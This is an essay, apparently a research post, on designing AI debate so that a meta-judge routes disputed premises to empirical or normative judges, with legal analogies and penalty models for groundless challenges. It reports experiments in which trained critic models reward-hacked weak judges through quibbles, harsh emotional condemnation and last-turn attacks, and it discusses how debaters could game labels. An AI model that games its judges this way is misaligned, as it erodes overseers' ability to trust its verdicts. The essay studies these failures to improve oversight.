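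The bankruptcy court had already established the basic facts, and the remaining question was whether the pair had done business as two strangers would. The U.S. Supreme Court considered what kind of question this was and which court was better suited to answer it. It concluded that the standard of review depends on whether answering the question takes "primarily legal or factual work". Here the work was mostly factual, so the decision of the bankruptcy court, which had heard the witnesses, would stand unless that court had clearly erred.

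Six years later, *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024) seemed to undermine this test. A man facing removal from the United States argued that his departure would cause extreme hardship to his son, a citizen. The appeal court could review only questions of law, and the Supreme Court held that the hardship ruling qualified. It added that a mixed question requiring close attention to the facts is still mixed and is "therefore a 'question of law'", which would mean that no amount of factual work could make a mixed question factual.

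In 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court returned to the earlier test by seven votes to two in a case about veterans' disability claims, summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Bufkin v. Collins*. An official had to decide whether the evidence for and against a claim was roughly balanced. The Court repeated its words about legal and factual work, found this question about as factual as a question can be, and applied the clear-error standard. Newman thinks the decision unequivocally rejected the troublesome language of 2024.

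The U.S. Supreme Court gave a simpler explanation in March 2026, in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*. An asylum seeker testified that a hitman in El Salvador had threatened him for years. The immigration judge believed him but ruled that what he had suffered did not amount to persecution. Some appeals courts had deferred to such rulings as a whole, while others had tried, not always carefully, to separate the facts from the application of the law. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the immigration statute requires deference to the whole ruling. The 2024 case did not prevent this, because it concerned whether a court could review a ruling at all. Calling something a question of law for that purpose doesn't determine how closely the court should review it.

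In AI debate, too, the best label for choosing a judge may not be the best for setting the burden of proof, and a designer might use the label for both. The meta-judge's instructions should therefore specify what the label is for. A general rule can also replace case-by-case rulings. In the asylum case, Congress had settled who makes the final decision on persecution, and a designer could do the same for types of premise that keep coming up.

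Newman doubts that predominance is the right test even for courts. Deciding whether facts meet a legal standard is legal work, however many facts a court has to sort through. The test is weaker still in AI debate, because a debater can influence which part seems to predominate. If the asserter fills the transcript with toxicology, "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe" will look mostly empirical, even when the debate depends on one sentence about acceptable risk. A meta-judge who goes by what the debaters still dispute is harder to fool in this way, because conceded toxicology doesn't count.

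In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court combined two of the approaches. It reviewed the legal and factual parts separately and reserved the predominance test for questions that "can be reduced no further". A meta-judge could likewise try to split a premise first and weigh it as a whole only if that fails.

### Which judge is better placed

In *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that attaching the label "law" or "fact" is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". Newman quotes this remark and the Court's observation that the choice has often depended on which judge is "better positioned" to decide. The case concerned a man who had confessed to murder after a 58-minute police interrogation. A statute required federal courts to presume that a state court's findings of fact were correct, so it mattered whether the voluntariness of the confession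 was a question of fact.

The Court decided that it was a question of law. It relied partly on earlier cases and on what Congress had intended, but also on practical considerations. A judge's impression of the witnesses was not crucial, and interrogations take place in secret and under pressure. Earlier the same year, in *Wainwright v. Witt*, the Court had applied the same statute to a ruling on whether a potential juror's views about the death penalty made the juror too biased to serve. It called that a factual issue, largely because the trial judge had watched the juror answer. Both questions required a judge to apply a standard to facts, and the labels differed largely because only in *Witt* was the trial judge better placed than an appeals court to decide.

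Legal scholars disagree about how far the label depends on practical considerations. According to *Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law*, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think it depends entirely on them, including how the possible decision-makers relate to one another and whether the matter is general or specific. *All Mixed Up About Mixed Questions* argues that there really are distinct kinds of issue and that courts should separate them when they are mixed, but it accepts that some issues call for a policy choice about who is best equipped to decide.

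The meta-judge could likewise rule on which judge is better placed to settle the debaters' disagreement, instead of on whether the premise is empirical or normative. It would then not have to decide whether "cruel" has a purely descriptive meaning. The empirical judge is better placed if the debaters disagree about what the dogs felt, and the normative judge is if they disagree about whether a medical benefit excuses the pain.

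But asking which judge is better placed to decide can go wrong when one judge is more capable overall. Knowing toxicology gives nobody special authority over how much risk the people in the valley should bear, yet an empirical judge who reads faster and reasons better might seem better placed to decide every point, including that one. The instructions should therefore limit the comparison to the evidence and reasons that bear on the disputed point. Even then, debaters may find the outcome harder to predict than a ruling on the label, which would make more challenges worth filing.

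A sensible compromise is to use the label when the disputed part is clearly of one kind, and to ask about placement only in other cases. Judge William Norris did something similar in *United States v. McConney* (1984), the appeal decision that first gave reasons for the predominance test. He left questions about ordinary human conduct to the trial court and kept questions requiring "judgment about the values that animate legal principles" for the appeal court.

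Newman suggests that the label may also depend on how much courts want a clear rule, a possibility that Newman says deserves more research. Police need to know in advance what counts as probable cause for a search, so appeal courts decide that question afresh and build up a standard. Nobody could write a precise rule for every careless act, so courts mostly leave negligence to the jury. If the same reasoning applies to AI debate, the designer should care most about routing premises that recur, such as those about the acceptable risk from drinking water, because inconsistent answers to them would affect many debates.

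### Who judges the meta-judge

Which judge is better placed is partly a normative question. If the two judges would make different mistakes about the pesticide, preferring one means taking a view on whether a needless ban is worse than an unsafe permit. Even labelling the premise can require a value judgement when no written convention covers it. A challenger who loses before the meta-judge could therefore object that it was the wrong kind of judge to rule on the label. Somebody would have to rule on that objection, and the loser could object to that ruling too.

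Adding another meta-judge doesn't by itself make the final ruling more reliable. If the second meta-judge's ruling replaces the first's and is also right 80% of the time, the only change is that the dispute takes 20 minutes instead of 10.

American arbitration law has faced the same kind of regress. Many contracts require the parties to bring disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The parties may then disagree about whether a particular dispute falls under this requirement, and about whether the court or the arbitrator should decide that question. In *First Options v. Kaplan* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a court decides it unless there is clear and unmistakable evidence that the parties agreed to leave it to the arbitrator.

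*Henry Schein v. Archer & White* (2019) dealt with contracts that let the arbitrator decide whether a dispute is subject to arbitration. Some lower courts had still decided that question themselves when they thought the argument for arbitration was "wholly groundless". The Supreme Court rejected this exception, partly because it would lead to more litigation over whether an argument was wholly groundless or merely groundless. *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024) raised the further question of who decides which contract governs when two conflict. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had two contracts with the same users. One let an arbitrator decide what was subject to arbitration, and the other sent disputes to California courts. The Supreme Court held that a court must decide which contract governs.

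The regress ends in these cases because a court has the authority to end it, even without a perfectly neutral judge. A designer can do the same with a written rule that the meta-judge's ruling is final and no debater may contest its competence. Some wrong rulings will then stand, though the designer can review a sample of rulings between training runs and rewrite the instructions. The reasoning in *Henry Schein* also counts against adding a filter to stop obviously groundless challenges from reaching the meta-judge. Somebody would have to apply the filter, and the debaters would argue about that too. A ruling takes only 10 minutes, so it is simpler to let the meta-judge reject such challenges.

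France has a standing court, the Tribunal des conflits, for similar disputes over whether a case belongs to its administrative or its ordinary courts. The administrative courts hear disputes with public authorities, and the ordinary courts hear civil and criminal cases. Equal numbers of judges from the highest court of each system sit on the tribunal, so neither system can outvote the other. The tribunal rules when the government objects that an ordinary court has taken an administrative case, or when both systems have declined a case. Courts can also refer doubtful cases in advance, and the tribunal can step in when the two systems have issued contradictory judgments. A debate designer could likewise have equal numbers of people trained as empirical and as normative judges rule on labels, although a panel with an even number of members would need a way to break ties.

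The tribunal hears only a few dozen of the many cases that French courts handle each year. That is an encouraging sign that a settled boundary rarely causes trouble, but AI debaters would probably raise more disputes. In France, only the prefect, the state's local representative, can raise the government's objection to the ordinary courts hearing a case, so a private litigant who dislikes those courts cannot use it. The closest imitation would be to let the empirical and normative judges refer doubtful premises to the meta-judge and to give debaters no right to file challenges. Debaters would still try to persuade a judge to make a referral, but they could no longer trigger a ruling themselves.

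### Whether arguing about the label helps

The meta-judge could also hear a short debate about the label before ruling. The October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues give some reason to expect this to help human meta-judges more reliably than model ones. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, and reading the exchange made human judges about 16 percentage points more accurate. When a single model argued for one assigned answer and the judge could question it, human accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A meta-judge who hears arguments should therefore hear them from both sides.

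The results for model judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the score expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and that these models already knew most of the relevant facts.

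None of the judges ruled on a label, so any lesson for the meta-judge is an inference. If the suggested explanation is right, debate about labels should usually help less than debate about facts, because the meta-judge already has most of the information it needs from the premise and the binding statements about what is in dispute. The exceptions are technical premises that contain a hidden policy choice, such as an estimate of human risk from animal studies. A meta-judge with no training in toxicology might not notice the choice unless a debater pointed it out.

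Suppose that hearing arguments takes an extra 15 minutes, and let H again be the harm from one misrouted premise, measured in judge time. The arguments are worth hearing when the gain in accuracy multiplied by H exceeds 15 minutes. H must therefore be more than about 94 minutes if the gain is 16 percentage points, or more than 300 minutes if it is 5. The larger gain is probably too optimistic, because many of the human judges began with a false belief, which left a lot of room for improvement.

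A meta-judge could rule at once when it is confident and ask for arguments when it isn't. Human judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, though only 27.6% of judgments met that cutoff. Nobody knows whether people's confidence predicts their accuracy equally well when they rule on labels.

Honest arguments about the label can have side effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) starts from the observation that a debater can usually win in several ways and may choose among them for reasons of its own. In the paper's example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe picks evidence that also hints that somebody neglected its maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict on the bridge but also learns of the possible neglect, which nobody asked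 about.

The proofs use a formal model of debate and involve no tests on AI systems. One debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the other can halt the process and have the judge check one step. A debater who knows a secret can shift every report up or down, depending on the secret. If the shifts are small enough, the chance of winning barely changes. But the information revealed about the secret grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until there is nothing left to reveal. The possibility that truthful framing could mislead a judge is part of the motivation, but the proofs only address how much a transcript discloses.

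Framing would still be a problem in arguments about labels. The challenger in the pesticide debate could tell the meta-judge that "whether infants should bear this risk without their parents' consent is a moral question". That is true and a good reason for the label "normative", but the normative judge would read it first if the designer passed on the whole transcript. So the judge who hears the premise should receive only the ruling on the label.

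Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy: letting the opponent ask the judge to check a run of recent reports for a consistent lean, as well as single reports for large errors. Random errors cancel out over a longer run, so a check on 100 reports can detect a lean one-tenth the size of the smallest that a check on one report can detect. In their model, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose reports lean by more than a certain amount wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, though. A designer could apply the same idea to the meta-judge by checking its rulings in batches, which might reveal a slight preference for "normative" that no single ruling would show.

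### Wording and flooding

A debater can also get a premise labeled empirical by replacing a value claim with a report of what people accept, such as "regulators in most countries accept one extra case per million". The meta-judge would be right to label that empirical, but it could also add a one-line note of what the empirical judge's ruling will establish, which here is how regulators behave. The opponent could then quote the note if the debater later claims that the ruling established more.

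Smaller changes in wording may also affect the label, because single cue words such as "should" strongly affected models' answers to questions about candidates. If the meta-judge is a model, it can easily label several paraphrases of the premise, including one from each debater. If the label changes with the wording, that suggests the premise is mixed or the meta-judge is relying on cues.

Debaters can also use up the meta-judge's time. Under a fixed limit of, say, two challenges per debate, the challenger would save them for the premises with the largest routing gain, which is roughly where rulings matter most. But the asserter can exploit the limit by using more false labels than the challenger can contest. If it falsely labels five premises, at least three will go unchallenged. In a recursive debate, ruling only on the premise that finally reaches a judge avoids this problem, because there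 is only one label to contest. Where judges hear several premises, the designer needs either to limit the number of premises as well as the number of challenges, or to penalize misuse.

### Reusing rulings

A meta-judge who starts afresh each time takes c_M for every dispute. The time per dispute falls if old rulings bind new debates. Suppose that looking for a matching precedent takes time c_L and that a share r of disputes have one. The expected time per dispute is then

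c_L + (1 − r) × c_M.

If a search takes 2 minutes and finds a match 70% of the time, a dispute takes 5 minutes on average instead of 10. Precedents save time whenever r is greater than c_L/c_M, which here is 20%.

Reusing rulings also makes the meta-judge's mistakes predictable. Suppose it has ruled on 50 kinds of premise and got ten of them wrong. Without precedents, a false label would survive a challenge about one time in five, so if the routing gain is 0.20, the debater's expected gain is 0.04. With precedents, the debater can find out which ten rulings are wrong and build its arguments around those kinds of premise. A false label that matches a wrong ruling survives every time, and the debater gets the full 0.20. Trained debaters would probably discover these rulings without looking them up, because arguments that relied on them would keep winning.

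A ruling that will become a precedent therefore deserves more care. Asking three independent meta-judges and following the majority takes 30 minutes, but that is 36 seconds per dispute if 50 later disputes rely on the ruling. The designer should also be able to withdraw a precedent when an audit finds it wrong, or when debaters start to rely on it suspiciously often.

Precedents do not end these disputes, because a debater can always claim that a new premise is different. If the meta-judge has labelled "this residue causes liver disease in rats" as empirical, a challenger may say that the ruling doesn't cover a claim about people, because extrapolating from rats to people requires a policy choice. That objection has some force, and an earlier debate may not have prepared the judge to rule on it. When Carro and colleagues questioned human judges on a subject related to the debate they had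 read, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not reliably better than guessing.

The history of mixed questions suggests that a third judge's rulings could also be inconsistent. The phrase first appeared in an American federal opinion in 1807, and courts have since used it in more than 10,000 opinions. Yet Newman still finds four approaches to such questions, and the Supreme Court admitted in 1982 that its own decisions had been inconsistent. A designer has an advantage over the courts because one person can keep the list of precedents and remove contradictions before the next training run.

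## Making the loser of a classification challenge pay

Even with a meta-judge who is right 80% of the time, a groundless challenge in the pesticide debate is worth 0.04 to the challenger, because a failed challenge carries no penalty. A designer can change this by imposing a penalty, P, on whoever loses a challenge. P has the same unit as the routing gain, G, so a penalty of 0.10 is equivalent to a fall of ten percentage points in a debater's chance of winning. The thresholds below are calculated from a simple model, not taken from a published source, and nobody appears to have tested them.

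### When a challenge is worth filing

Suppose a challenge succeeds with probability q. The challenger gains G if it succeeds and pays P if it fails, so its average gain is

q × G − (1 − q) × P.

The challenger's expected gain from filing is positive when q is greater than P/(G + P). For example, if G is 0.20 and P is 0.10, the challenger should file only if its chance of success is better than one in three.

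A valid challenge succeeds when the meta-judge is right, so q = a. A groundless one succeeds only when the meta-judge is wrong, so q = 1 − a. To deter groundless challenges without also deterring valid ones, the penalty has to satisfy

G(1 − a)/a < P < Ga/(1 − a).

With a = 0.8, P can be between 0.25G and 4G, or between 0.05 and 0.80 in the pesticide debate. With a = 0.6, the range shrinks to 0.67G–1.5G. With a = 0.5, the two limits meet, because the ruling is no better than chance and a penalty discourages both kinds of challenge equally.

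A penalty equal to G is within the range for any meta-judge who does better than a coin toss, so it is a safe choice when the designer doesn't know *a*. But with a smaller penalty, more doubtful labels get challenged. Suppose *a* = 0.8 and the challenger thinks there is a 60% chance that the label is false. The challenge then has a 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 chance of success. That is above the threshold for filing if P = G (0.5), but below it if P = 2G (0.67).

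The range also narrows if the meta-judge favors one label. If it is right about 95% of normative premises but only 65% of empirical ones, as in the earlier example, P must be above 0.54G to deter groundless challenges to the label "empirical" and below 1.86G to allow valid challenges to the label "normative". This range is much narrower than the average accuracy of 80% suggests. A higher penalty for challenging "empirical" labels than for challenging "normative" ones would help.

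### One penalty for many premises

Different premises have different routing gains, and the designer may not know them. A fixed penalty must be high enough to deter groundless challenges where G is largest and low enough to allow valid ones where G is smallest. A penalty can do both only if the largest G is less than (a/(1 − a))² times the smallest.

| Accuracy of the meta-judge (a) | Lowest useful penalty | Highest useful penalty | Largest G must be less than |
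|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None | No range works |
| 0.6 | 0.67G | 1.5G | 2.25 times the smallest |
| 0.7 | 0.43G | 2.33G | 5.4 times the smallest |
| 0.8 | 0.25G | 4G | 16 times the smallest |
| 0.85 | 0.18G | 5.67G | 32 times the smallest |

A single penalty may not work for every premise, even when the highest workable penalty for each is 16 times the lowest. When the whole pesticide debate depends on the premise about residues, that premise's routing gain is 0.40. If a side premise changes the asserter's chance of winning by only five percentage points, and the judges differ over it by the same amount as before, its routing gain is 0.02. With a = 0.8, the penalty would have to be above 0.10 for the main premise and below 0.08 for the side premise.

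The designer could choose 0.10 and accept that nobody will challenge false labels on side premises. That seems tolerable, since those labels barely affect the result. Or the designer could estimate G for each premise, perhaps by using models of the two judges to predict how likely each judge is to accept it, and charge that amount. This works if the estimate is within a factor of four of the true G when a = 0.8, but it must be within a factor of 1.5 when a = 0.6.

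### Challenges that only use up time

A debater can gain from a challenge that it expects to lose if arguing about the label leaves less time for the evidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) suggests how this might happen, using pairs of human debaters who argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The judge lost 0.05 points for each extra round, which discouraged long debates. The debaters had no such penalty, because the team didn't want a debater who expected to lose to make worse arguments just to finish sooner.

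These debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. In a quarter of those that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. If a dispute over a label used up one of the few rounds a judge is willing to read, it would probably help the debater whose case a reply would refute.

Let N be the value of this delay to the challenger, who gains it whatever the ruling. To deter groundless challenges, P must now exceed ((1 − a)G + N)/a. With N = 0.02, this threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.075 in the pesticide debate. Even if both judges would treat the premise identically, so that G is zero, the penalty must exceed 0.025 to deter a challenge filed purely for delay.

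Instead of raising P, the designer could charge a flat fee of N for every challenge, successful or not, which would cancel the value of the delay. Deducting the words used on a challenge from the challenger's own allowance would have a similar effect, and the designer wouldn't have to estimate N.

### Charging the asserter too

If only challengers pay, an asserter can attach a false label at no risk. Suppose the opponent challenges false labels with probability r. A false label fails only if the opponent challenges it and the meta-judge rules correctly, which happens with probability ra. Otherwise the asserter gains G. A penalty on the asserter therefore deters false labels when it is greater than

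G(1 − ra)/(ra).

With r = 0.9 and a = 0.8, this is 0.39G, or about 0.08 in the pesticide debate. It rises to 1.5G if the opponent challenges only half of all false labels, and to 11.5G if the opponent challenges one in ten. In the pesticide debate, 11.5G is 2.3, more than twice the value of winning the whole debate.

Penalising only challengers makes this worse because it lowers r, the share of false labels that the opponent challenges. If asserters face no penalty when a false label is exposed, the label is worth 0.056 to them when the opponent challenges 90% of false labels, and 0.12 when a stiffer penalty on challengers cuts that share to 50%. A designer who responds to many groundless challenges by raising P above Ga/(1 − a) deters valid challenges as well. The asserter can then choose its judge freely and gain the full 0.20.

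Penalising only the asserter has the opposite fault, since challengers again risk nothing by making groundless challenges. Competitive policy debate in American schools and colleges comes close to this arrangement. The team opposing a plan can argue that the plan falls outside the set topic. If the judge agrees, the proposing team usually loses the round, but if the judge disagrees, the opposing team has lost only some speaking time. Proposing teams sometimes ask the judge to vote against the opposing team for raising a groundless objection.

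With both penalties in place, an honest asserter should have little reason to fear a challenge. If a correct label sends the premise to the opponent's preferred judge, the opponent has no reason to object. If it sends the premise to the asserter's preferred judge, the penalty on challengers discourages groundless objections.

### Who receives the penalty

AI debate stops being zero-sum if the loser of a challenge loses P points and nobody gains them. Every challenge then reduces the debaters' combined score. Two copies of one model might learn to leave each other's false labels unchallenged, because both do better on average when neither risks a penalty.

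If the loser pays P to the opponent, the game stays zero-sum but the thresholds change. When the penalty is the same for both debaters, a successful challenger receives G + P and an unsuccessful one pays P. Groundless challenges are unprofitable when P is above G(1 − a)/(2a − 1), which is 0.33G at a = 0.8 and 2G at a = 0.6. P no longer has an upper limit, because a valid challenge succeeds more than half the time and gains more when it succeeds than it loses when it fails. False labels become slightly harder to deter, since the asserter collects P whenever a valid challenge fails. With r = 0.9 and a = 0.8, the penalty needed to deter them rises from 0.39G to 0.52G.

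If the penalty has no upper limit, a designer can use the same one for every premise, provided it is large enough for the premise with the largest G. When G is 0.40 and a = 0.8, a penalty of about 0.21 is enough. With a less accurate meta-judge (a = 0.6), it has to be just over 1. Winning an argument about a label would then matter more to a debater than winning the debate, and the designer would mostly be training systems to argue about labels.

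Transfers also work badly for a mixed premise when no convention determines its label. If the ruling is equally likely to go either way, the challenger wins G + P half the time and loses P the other half, for an average gain of G/2 however large P is. Such a premise needs a written convention, or the debaters should split it into empirical and normative parts.

Under either arrangement, the penalty should affect the debaters' training scores but not the verdict. A debater can misclassify a premise and still be right about the pesticide, so if losing a challenge changed the verdict, the regulator could be led to the wrong decision.

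### Loser-pays rules in court

A transfer between debaters resembles the English rule, under which the loser of a lawsuit pays the winner's legal costs. Florida tried this rule in medical malpractice cases in the early 1980s, and its Third District Court of Appeal described the purpose as discouraging "nonmeritorious" claims.

*Estimating the Effects of the English Rule* summarises earlier studies, which found that plaintiffs won more often at trial and received larger awards and settlements under the rule. It then re-examines the Florida experiment, allowing for the possibility that the rule changed which cases remained, and finds that both the mean and the median settlement increased.

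These results fit the penalty model. If the penalty deters weak claims, the remaining ones should succeed more often. But plaintiffs would also win more often if the rule deterred people with good but uncertain claims, so a higher success rate doesn't show that the penalty was the right size. Similarly, if 90% of classification challenges succeeded, the penalty might be working well, or it might be so high that debaters contest only the most obviously false labels. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of unchallenged labels.

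Theory also predicts that the English rule discourages settlement, because plaintiffs demand more to settle. In AI debate, the closest equivalent to settling is accepting the opponent's label. A large transfer could make debaters less likely to do so when both predict that they will win the ruling. Two copies of the same model should usually make similar predictions about the ruling, so this may be a smaller problem than in court.

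### Baseball's challenge quota

A quota penalises failed challenges without a direct charge. In the 2026 season, Major League Baseball introduced a system that lets players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, which an automated strike zone then checks. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails, which leaves it fewer chances to contest later calls.

Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged about 2.6% of ball and strike calls. By mid-June, players had made 4,452 challenges and won 53.3% of them, according to Baseball-Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

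Players seem to become less selective when they lose less by failing. Teams with both challenges left won 60.2% of the challenges they made in the first inning but only 36.3% in the ninth, when an unused challenge is about to expire. Teams with one challenge left in the ninth won 45.7%, perhaps because they still wanted to save it for a worse call. Players also appear to take more risks when more depends on the call. They won 58.9% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter and 38.3% on a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the batter's turn. The formula predicts this, since a larger G lowers the chance of success needed to make a challenge worthwhile.

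Some of the evidence is less clear. Baseball-Reference also groups challenges by how much the situation could affect the game's result. Players won 46.5% in the most important situations, 56.6% in the next group and 51.2% in the least important. Some pitches may be harder to judge. Players also mostly lose challenges because they misjudged the pitch, whereas a debater who files a groundless challenge may know that the label is correct and be counting on the meta-judge to make a mistake.

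A quota would have a serious weakness in a recursive debate. The last premise may decide the debate, and a debater who reaches it with a challenge left has no other use for it. The debater then loses nothing by making a groundless challenge, which is worth 0.08 when G = 0.40 and a = 0.8. The designer could prevent this by giving debaters a small bonus for each challenge they have left at the end, which amounts to imposing a penalty of P for a failed challenge.

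Letting a debater keep each challenge that succeeds does help when the asserter attaches more false labels than a fixed limit would let the debater contest. A challenger who starts with two challenges and faces five false labels can contest an average of 4.7 of them if a = 0.8, and about four if a = 0.6.

### Forfeited bonds

Some blockchain services use money to discourage both false claims and groundless disputes. UMA runs a system that supplies facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain. Anyone making a claim puts down a bond and gets it back if nobody disputes the claim within a set period, usually two hours. A disputer must put down an equal bond. UMA's voters then decide who is right, and the loser forfeits its bond.

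UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives an example with bonds of 10,000 USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. The winner gets its own bond back plus half of the loser's, and UMA keeps the other 5,000. A disputer with no other interest in the outcome would gain 5,000 or lose 10,000, so it should dispute only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. Debaters would have reason to dispute at a lower chance of winning, since they also gain G.

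UMA keeps half of the loser's bond because otherwise a dishonest claimant who saw a dispute coming could dispute the claim first from another account and recover both bonds. AI debate has only one possible challenger, so a designer could safely give that challenger the whole penalty.

UMA's advice on choosing a bond matches the two limits in the model. It recommends larger bonds when a false claim could move a lot of money, but warns that a very large bond may discourage people from disputing bad claims, partly because they could lose that amount if the ruling goes against them. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* describes a prediction market with a fixed bond, where someone who proposes the outcome of a bet puts down $750 and earns $2 if nobody objects. If we ignore anything the proposer could win in a dispute, proposing is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the bond is below about 0.27%.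 Yet even if the system caught 99% of false proposals, the bond would not deter anyone who could make more than $74,250 from a false one.

UMA reports that 99.8% of requests never reach its voters. This suggests bonds can keep disputes rare. But many of the requests are probably routine, and the figure doesn't measure how many false claims went undisputed.

Arbitrum, a network that processes blockchain transactions, shows how much easier the problem is when rulings are reliable. Two parties who disagree about a claim can enter a challenge, which a program decides, and the loser forfeits its bond. According to Arbitrum, the protocol guarantees that an honest party always wins, which no meta-judge could guarantee for a word like "safe". In the model, Arbitrum's guarantee means *a* is 1, so any positive penalty deters groundless challenges and no penalty, however high, deters valid ones.

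### Penalties in debate research

In the original 2018 proposal for AI debate, as Michael and colleagues describe it, a judge should penalize a debater caught in a lie by automatically voting against them. With this penalty, no debater should want to lie if lies are easier to refute than truths and debaters play perfectly.

Michael and colleagues dropped the rule in their 2023 study because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges couldn't always tell whether someone had lied. They asked judges only to estimate which answer was correct. Judges still usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie, but in some debates the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. In about 8% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict (only about two debates), the honest debater had been caught saying something false. These cases illustrate the danger of a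 maximum penalty when rulings are imperfect.

Applying the 2018 rule to labels would have the same drawback. A challenger in the pesticide debate who lost a ruling would forfeit its remaining 0.35 chance of winning, a penalty of 1.75G. That is acceptable with a = 0.8 but too high with a = 0.6. On a side premise with a routing gain of 0.02, the same forfeit would be 17.5G, and a valid challenge would be worth filing only if the meta-judge were right about 95% of the time. Michael and colleagues expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, but for labels, the rulings would also have to become more accurate.

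Two training experiments from 2026 suggest what happens when objections carry no penalty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The team penalised turns that were too long or badly formatted, but added no separate penalty for false criticism.

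Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. It learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few. Conceding a correct solution earned the critic almost no reward, while an objection that swayed two votes out of eight earned 0.25. The penalty model predicts this behavior when P is zero. If a meta-judge's votes determined rewards in the same way, a challenger could earn rewards from groundless challenges without winning any of them. Deciding each challenge by majority and penalizing the loser would remove those rewards.

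Training with a critic still helped overall. It kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer than training without one, and the solver reached a slightly higher peak accuracy. These gains depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A designer should probably limit the length of a challenge as well as penalising failed challenges, although a short limit makes it harder to explain a subtle error.

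*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports worse behaviour in a similar experiment. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, though the solutions kept improving. These results came from one set of runs with a single random seed.

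Wells and colleagues blame the critic's last word and the lack of any reward for honesty. They suggest a large penalty when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, but they haven't tested it and worry that fixing one failure at a time could become "whack-a-mole". A judge would also have to decide which criticisms are spurious. Suppose the judge upholds 70% of groundless objections and 80% of valid ones. If the loser simply forfeits the penalty, it would have to be between 2.33G and 4G to deter groundless objections but not valid ones, where G is the critic's gain from an upheld objection. If training taught the critic to win groundless objections as often as valid ones, no penalty could deter one kind without deterring the other.

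Another approach is to let the opponent agree, as a debater in the two-judge protocol can by accepting a label. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, lets the critic support or oppose a proposed answer, so it never has to argue against its own assessment. But that critic was not trained to win, and the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained stopped agreeing, although it was allowed to agree. Allowing draws didn't help in that team's preliminary tests either.

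A designer could make penalties rely less on the meta-judge by including some premises whose labels are already known and penalising debaters according to the correct answer, which makes *a* equal to 1 for those premises. Kenton and colleagues did something comparable when they rewarded a critic according to the known answers to problems. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. If labels work the same way, premises with known labels could teach debaters to recognise a valid challenge sooner than to win one.

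## Sending disputed premises to the normative judge by default

Penalties work only if somebody rules on each disputed label, and some of those rulings will be wrong. A designer could avoid the rulings by sending every premise with a disputed label to the normative judge. Once the challenger objects to a label, the normative judge decides the whole premise, and nobody hears arguments about the objection. In the pesticide debate, this saves the meta-judge's 10 minutes.

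### Which mistake is worse

The case for this default is that sending a normative premise to the empirical judge does more harm than the reverse mistake. Suppose the empirical judge accepts the premise "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe" after studying the toxicology. The judge has then also decided that the people of the valley should live with a small extra risk of liver disease. They had a right to a say in that choice, but they may never find out that anybody made it, because the ruling looks like a scientific finding.

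This argument holds if the normative judge is a panel of residents or a model trained on residents' verdicts, because the default then gives the choice back to residents. If the judge is instead a model trained on the views of a few contractors, the default only moves the choice from one outsider to another.

The case against the default is that a debater can use the normative judge to avoid the evidence. "No study has found a rise in disease at 5 micrograms per litre" is an empirical premise, but a normative judge who dislikes pesticides might reject it anyway. Debate seems to help people judge disputed facts, and that benefit would be lost. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser, even when they already held strong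 beliefs. The debaters in the study mostly relied on evidence.

Arguments may matter less when the question is about values. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas, before a single judging model. When the debaters made their statements simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 84.5% of the time, even though the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, though some questions may have had a stronger side. When the debaters read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, they often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own. A debater who is losing on the evidence would gain a lot from a judge who relies on prior beliefs, if the judge already favored its conclusion.

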